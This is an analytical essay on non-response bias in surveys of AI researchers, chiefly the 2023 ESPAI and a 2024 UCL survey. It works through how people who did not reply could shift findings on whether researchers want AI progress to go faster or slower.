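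The true share who wanted slower progress could be from about 5%, if no non-respondents wanted it, to about 90%, if they all did. For faster progress, which 38.4% of respondents preferred, the range is about 6% to 91%.

Non-response could overturn some conclusions much more easily than others. The table takes three conclusions that are true of the respondents and shows what non-respondents would have to think for each to be false of the invited group as a whole. The last column gives the response rate at which each conclusion would hold whatever the non-respondents thought, if the respondents' percentages stayed the same.

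| Conclusion | What would make it false | Response rate needed to rule that out |
|---|---|---|
| More want faster progress than slower | Non-respondents favour slower by 0.7 points | 96% |
| No majority wants slower progress | 53% of non-respondents want slower, 18 points more than respondents | 77% |
| No majority wants faster progress | 52% of non-respondents want faster, 14 points more than respondents | 81% |

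The lead for faster progress is therefore very fragile, because it would disappear if slightly more non-respondents favored slower progress than faster. The finding that neither side has a majority is much safer, because non-respondents would have to differ greatly from respondents to overturn it.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human jobs. They wrote to the most cited AI researchers that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", and urged them to reply even, or especially, if they thought the exercise was misguided. Across the four groups, 31% replied.

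### Why the likely error is smaller

The result would reach either end of the 5% to 90% range only if all 15,681 non-respondents took the same side on a question that divided the respondents. That is very unlikely, and research on other surveys suggests that respondents and non-respondents usually differ only modestly.

In *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (2008), Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva compared 959 estimates from 59 studies that had some way of learning about non-respondents, such as administrative records. According to the National Research Council, they found very little correlation between the share of people who didn't reply and the size of the bias.

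Pew Research Center also compared a survey run in its usual way over five days, which got a 25% response rate, with a longer, more thorough one, which got 50%. The results differed by no more than chance would explain in 77 of 84 comparisons, and by 4 to 8 points in the other seven. This is reassuring about most survey results, but a 4-point error could erase the ESPAI's lead for faster progress. Even the thorough survey missed half of its sample, so those people's views remain unknown.

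A high response rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. A Belgian health survey with a 61% response rate produced an estimate of poor health 19% lower than that of the national census, which had a 96.5% response rate. Illness may have kept some people from taking part. A survey is most at risk of bias when what it measures also affects who replies.

Surveys also overstate how many people volunteer, because people who volunteer are more willing to answer surveys. This happens even within demographic groups, so weighting the replies by characteristics such as age and sex can't remove the error.

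Interest in a survey's topic can have the same effect. *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error among Members of Web Panel* describes Groves and colleagues' argument that this interest probably affects both whether people reply and what they answer. In *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004), Groves, Stanley Presser and Sarah Dipko invited people from five populations, such as teachers, to take surveys on five topics. People's odds of taking part were about 40% higher when the topic was likely to interest them.

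Suppose AI researchers who wanted slower progress had 40% higher odds of answering the ESPAI than everyone else. To produce the overall response rate of 15%, about 18.2% of them and 13.7% of everyone else would have replied. If s is the true share who want slower progress, then

reported share = s × 18.2% / (s × 18.2% + (1 − s) × 13.7%)

If people who wanted slower progress had 40% higher odds of responding, the reported 34.7% support for slowing would correspond to a true share of 28.6%, an overstatement of about six points. The true lead for faster progress would be 13 points instead of 3.7. But if people who wanted faster progress had the 40% higher odds, the true figures would be about 38% for slower and 32% for faster, so slower would lead.

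These examples assume that only one side is unusually keen to reply. But people who want AI to speed up may be as keen as those who want it to slow down, in which case most of the error in the lead would cancel out. An error of around six points is far more plausible than one of 30 or 50.

Müller and Bostrom's survey of AI experts shows that uneven response rates can affect the result. The survey received replies from 65% of the people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence, which Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised, but from only 10% of a Greek association of AI researchers. On average, the conference group gave a 24% chance that human-level AI would lead to an existential catastrophe, compared with 6% for the Greek group. The published average for all respondents was 18%. Weighting the survey's four groups by the number of people invited would have lowered it to about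 12%.

### AI Impacts' defences, applied to pace

AI Impacts argues that concerned researchers probably did not inflate the ESPAI's risk estimates much by replying more often. It mainly aims to defend the median estimate of at least 5% for human extinction or similar disempowerment. Some of its arguments are weaker for pace, where a small error could change whether more respondents appear to favor faster or slower progress.

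One defence is that the vague invitation gave people worried about extinction little reason to expect questions about it. But the invitation's stated topic, "the future of AI progress", is much closer to the pace question. Someone with strong feelings about how fast AI should advance might have found that topic interesting, whichever speed they preferred.

The invitation also included the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier surveys. In 2022, AI Impacts tried different combinations of logos and affiliations and saw no systematic difference in response rates. It says this wasn't a careful experiment, because other parts of the invitation changed too. Similar response rates wouldn't rule out bias, because one logo could attract a larger share of researchers who are worried about AI and another a larger share who are enthusiastic about it.

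Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, Grace and colleagues count 492 (15%) who then decided not to take it. They could see up to three pages before they had to answer anything, and the third page mentioned human extinction. If these people had replied, and their support for slower progress had been 20 percentage points higher or lower than respondents', the result would have moved by three points.

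The $50 payment is a stronger defence because it gave people with little interest in the topic a reason to reply to a survey that took a median of about 16 minutes. AI Impacts' pilot, which compared paid and unpaid groups, showed that payment brought in more people, but not that it made the respondents more representative. The $50 may also have mattered more to doctoral students than to well-paid engineers.

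Groves, Presser and Dipko tested whether payment weakens the effect of topic interest. *Experiments in Producing Nonresponse Bias* (2006), by Groves and colleagues, reports mixed results from later experiments on the same idea. The ESPAI pilot can't show whether payment has this effect on the pace question. Each pilot group had about 1,000 people, so at the usual response rate only about 35 to 40 in each would have answered that question. AI Impacts also later offered payment to the group that had not been promised any, which weakens the comparison between groups.

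AI Impacts also sent at least four reminders. Reminders reach people who missed the first email or were too busy to reply, and they can reduce bias if those people resemble the ones who never reply. But the National Research Council warns that raising the response rate doesn't automatically reduce bias, and that extraordinary efforts to raise it can even increase bias for some estimates. Grace and colleagues don't report whether people who replied immediately preferred a different pace from those who replied only after several reminders. If support for slowing fell with each reminder, it might be lower still among people who never replied.

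Two other defences concern people who had started the survey. About 95% of respondents reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw each question answered it. (This average excludes questions about respondents' backgrounds, questions that asked for written answers, and questions that only some people needed to answer.) If 4% of the people who saw the pace question skipped it, support for slower progress among everyone who saw it must be between about 33% and 37%, so skipping can't have changed that figure much.

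AI Impacts also argues that if many people had refused the survey because they disliked its questions, many others would have quit when they reached those questions, and few did. This is reasonable, but someone who has already spent ten minutes on a survey and expects $50 has a good reason to finish, even if the questions are annoying. The same person might have deleted the invitation if they had known what the questions were.

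The most direct defence is a comparison between people who replied and people who didn't. Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%. (AI Impacts' FAQ attributes the last figure to people who did their undergraduate study in Asia, and doesn't mention the industry figure.)

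The shortage of women probably had little effect on the pace result, because only about one in ten of the researchers were women. Even if women were 15 points more likely than men to want slower progress, including a representative share of women would raise the overall percentage wanting slower progress by only about half a point.

The shortage of industry researchers among respondents could matter more. If 30% of non-respondents worked in industry, then about 18% of respondents did. Suppose people in industry were also 20 points more likely than others to want slower progress and 20 points less likely to want faster progress. The survey would then have understated support for slower progress and overstated support for faster progress by two points each, enough to erase the lead for faster progress. If industry researchers had the opposite preferences, the true lead would be about twice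 as large as the reported one.

Comparing the jobs and citation counts of respondents and non-respondents is useful, but people with the same job can want AI to advance at very different speeds. The research on volunteering shows how a sample can match the population's demographics and still contain too many people of one kind. To rule out this bias, AI Impacts would need to know what some of the non-respondents think.

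### People who had thought little about the subject

AI Impacts also points to the 5% median for extinction or similar disempowerment among respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. A strong concern about extinction probably didn't lead these people to take the survey, so the overall median of at least 5% can't be due only to respondents who had thought more.

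This is good evidence for that particular claim, but AI Impacts and Grace and colleagues report no such check for preferred pace, and the extinction result can't replace one. Two people who both see a 5% chance of extinction can disagree completely about pace, because one thinks the risk is a reason to wait and the other thinks the benefits are worth it.

Anyone could use the published answers to check whether respondents who had thought little about the subject preferred a different pace from those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal". Of the 646 people who chose a speed, roughly 150 would be in the first group and about 270 in the second. With groups of this size, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points or more. It also couldn't show what pace uninterested researchers who ignored the survey wanted.

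AI Impacts thinks AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, and their possible effect on the result is easier to bound. AI Impacts treats the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest in the subject as a rough upper limit on the share who were safety researchers. If all of the 10.3% wanted slower progress and none belonged in the sample, removing them would reduce support for slowing from 34.7% to about 27%. The real effect is probably much smaller, since some of the 10.3% presumably wanted faster progress and some safety researchers do belong in the sample.

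### Researchers who ignore or refuse the survey

Several critics told Scientific American why they avoided the ESPAI. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people worried about existential risk, and he objected to being told to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task.

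Margaret Mitchell didn't reply to the survey because she generally ignores emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that it attracted people who get less email and people keen to be heard, and so more junior researchers.

The lower response rate among highly cited authors supports her point about seniority, but it doesn't seem to have changed the risk estimates much. Among all respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 59% of those with at least 1,000 citations and 56% of those with at least 10,000. The share was lower, at 48%, among people who had worked in their field for 20 years or more. Grace and colleagues report no similar comparison for pace.

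People who dislike a survey may still answer it. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, objected to what he called baseless speculation about extinction, but he had taken part and only later regretted it. His answers are in the results, and other critics may have replied too.

The missing critics could move the pace result in either direction. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is a distraction might want AI to go faster, or might want it to go slower because of present harms such as discrimination.

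In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they declined, but only 12 gave reasons. Two wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as advocacy for slowing AI progress and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". A researcher who refuses in order to prevent that advocacy probably doesn't want a slowdown, so these refusals would make support for slowing look too high.

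Twelve replies are too few to estimate how common this is. AI Impacts says that something like 10% of non-respondents might not have responded because of their opinions, but considers this unlikely and thinks the effect on the results would be small even then. On the pace question, the effect would be small for the share wanting slower progress but large for the gap between faster and slower. If 10% of non-respondents didn't respond because they wanted faster progress, and the rest had the same opinions as respondents, the true share for slower progress would be about 32%, three points below the published figure. But the lead for faster progress would be 12 points, more than three times the published lead. If the 10% all wanted slower progress instead, slower progress would lead by five points.

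Müller and Bostrom tried to find out what their non-respondents thought. One non-respondent, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, had called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom randomly chose 28 non-respondents from two of their groups and pressed them by email to answer, and three did. Only one of the three gave a later date for human-level AI than the median original respondent in the same group. The other 25 still didn't reply, so non-response limited the follow-up almost as much as the original survey.

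AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. A better-funded follow-up could, for example, offer 500 randomly chosen non-respondents a large payment to answer only the pace question. If 60% of them answered, their replies would represent 60% of the original non-respondents, and the range of possible results would shrink from 85 points wide to 34, plus some sampling error. That is still wide, but the replies would also give direct evidence of whether people who ignored the first invitation wanted a different speed.

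### The UCL survey's response rate

AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for the ESPAI. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the UCL survey because they count everyone who started it, whereas AI Impacts counts only the people whose answers the UCL team analysed.

For a fair comparison, the table uses the same calculation for both surveys. It counts everyone each team emailed, including the 1,607 ESPAI contacts whose addresses failed.

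| Stage | ESPAI, 2023 | UCL survey, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Counted as respondents or analysed | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

The ESPAI's response rate was two to three times the UCL survey's, whichever stage is used. Payment probably explains some of the difference, since the UCL team offered none. The team also sent only two reminders. Neither rate is unusual. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues cite the 8% response rate in Bao and colleagues' similar survey of AI scientists.

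The ESPAI's higher response rate does little by itself to reduce non-response bias. If respondents and non-respondents differ by 10 points, the bias is 8.5 points when 15% reply and 9.6 points when 4% do. Most people don't reply in either case, so the size of the difference matters much more than the response rate. It is plausible but unproven that the ESPAI's payments also reduced this difference by attracting less interested researchers, which would give it a larger advantage.

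AI Impacts also says that the UCL team apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys and doesn't appear to report efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias. In a later account, O'Donovan and colleagues explain that they excluded completed surveys unless the person had clicked "yes" on the consent form. They also mention the two reminders, which were meant to get more replies. But they don't compare respondents with non-respondents, so AI Impacts is right that its own survey did more to measure non-response bias.

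O'Donovan and colleagues accept that their survey probably has some self-selection bias, because people interested in answering such questions are unlikely to represent all AI researchers perfectly. Among the people in their analysis, 29% supported developing AI "as quickly as possible". About 51% of the invited people outside the analysis would have to support it for there to be a majority overall. A difference of 22 points is possible but would be unusually large. The finding that more people disagreed (roughly 40%) than agreed (29%) is less secure, because the gap would disappear if agreement exceeded disagreement by only half a percentage point among those outside the analysis.
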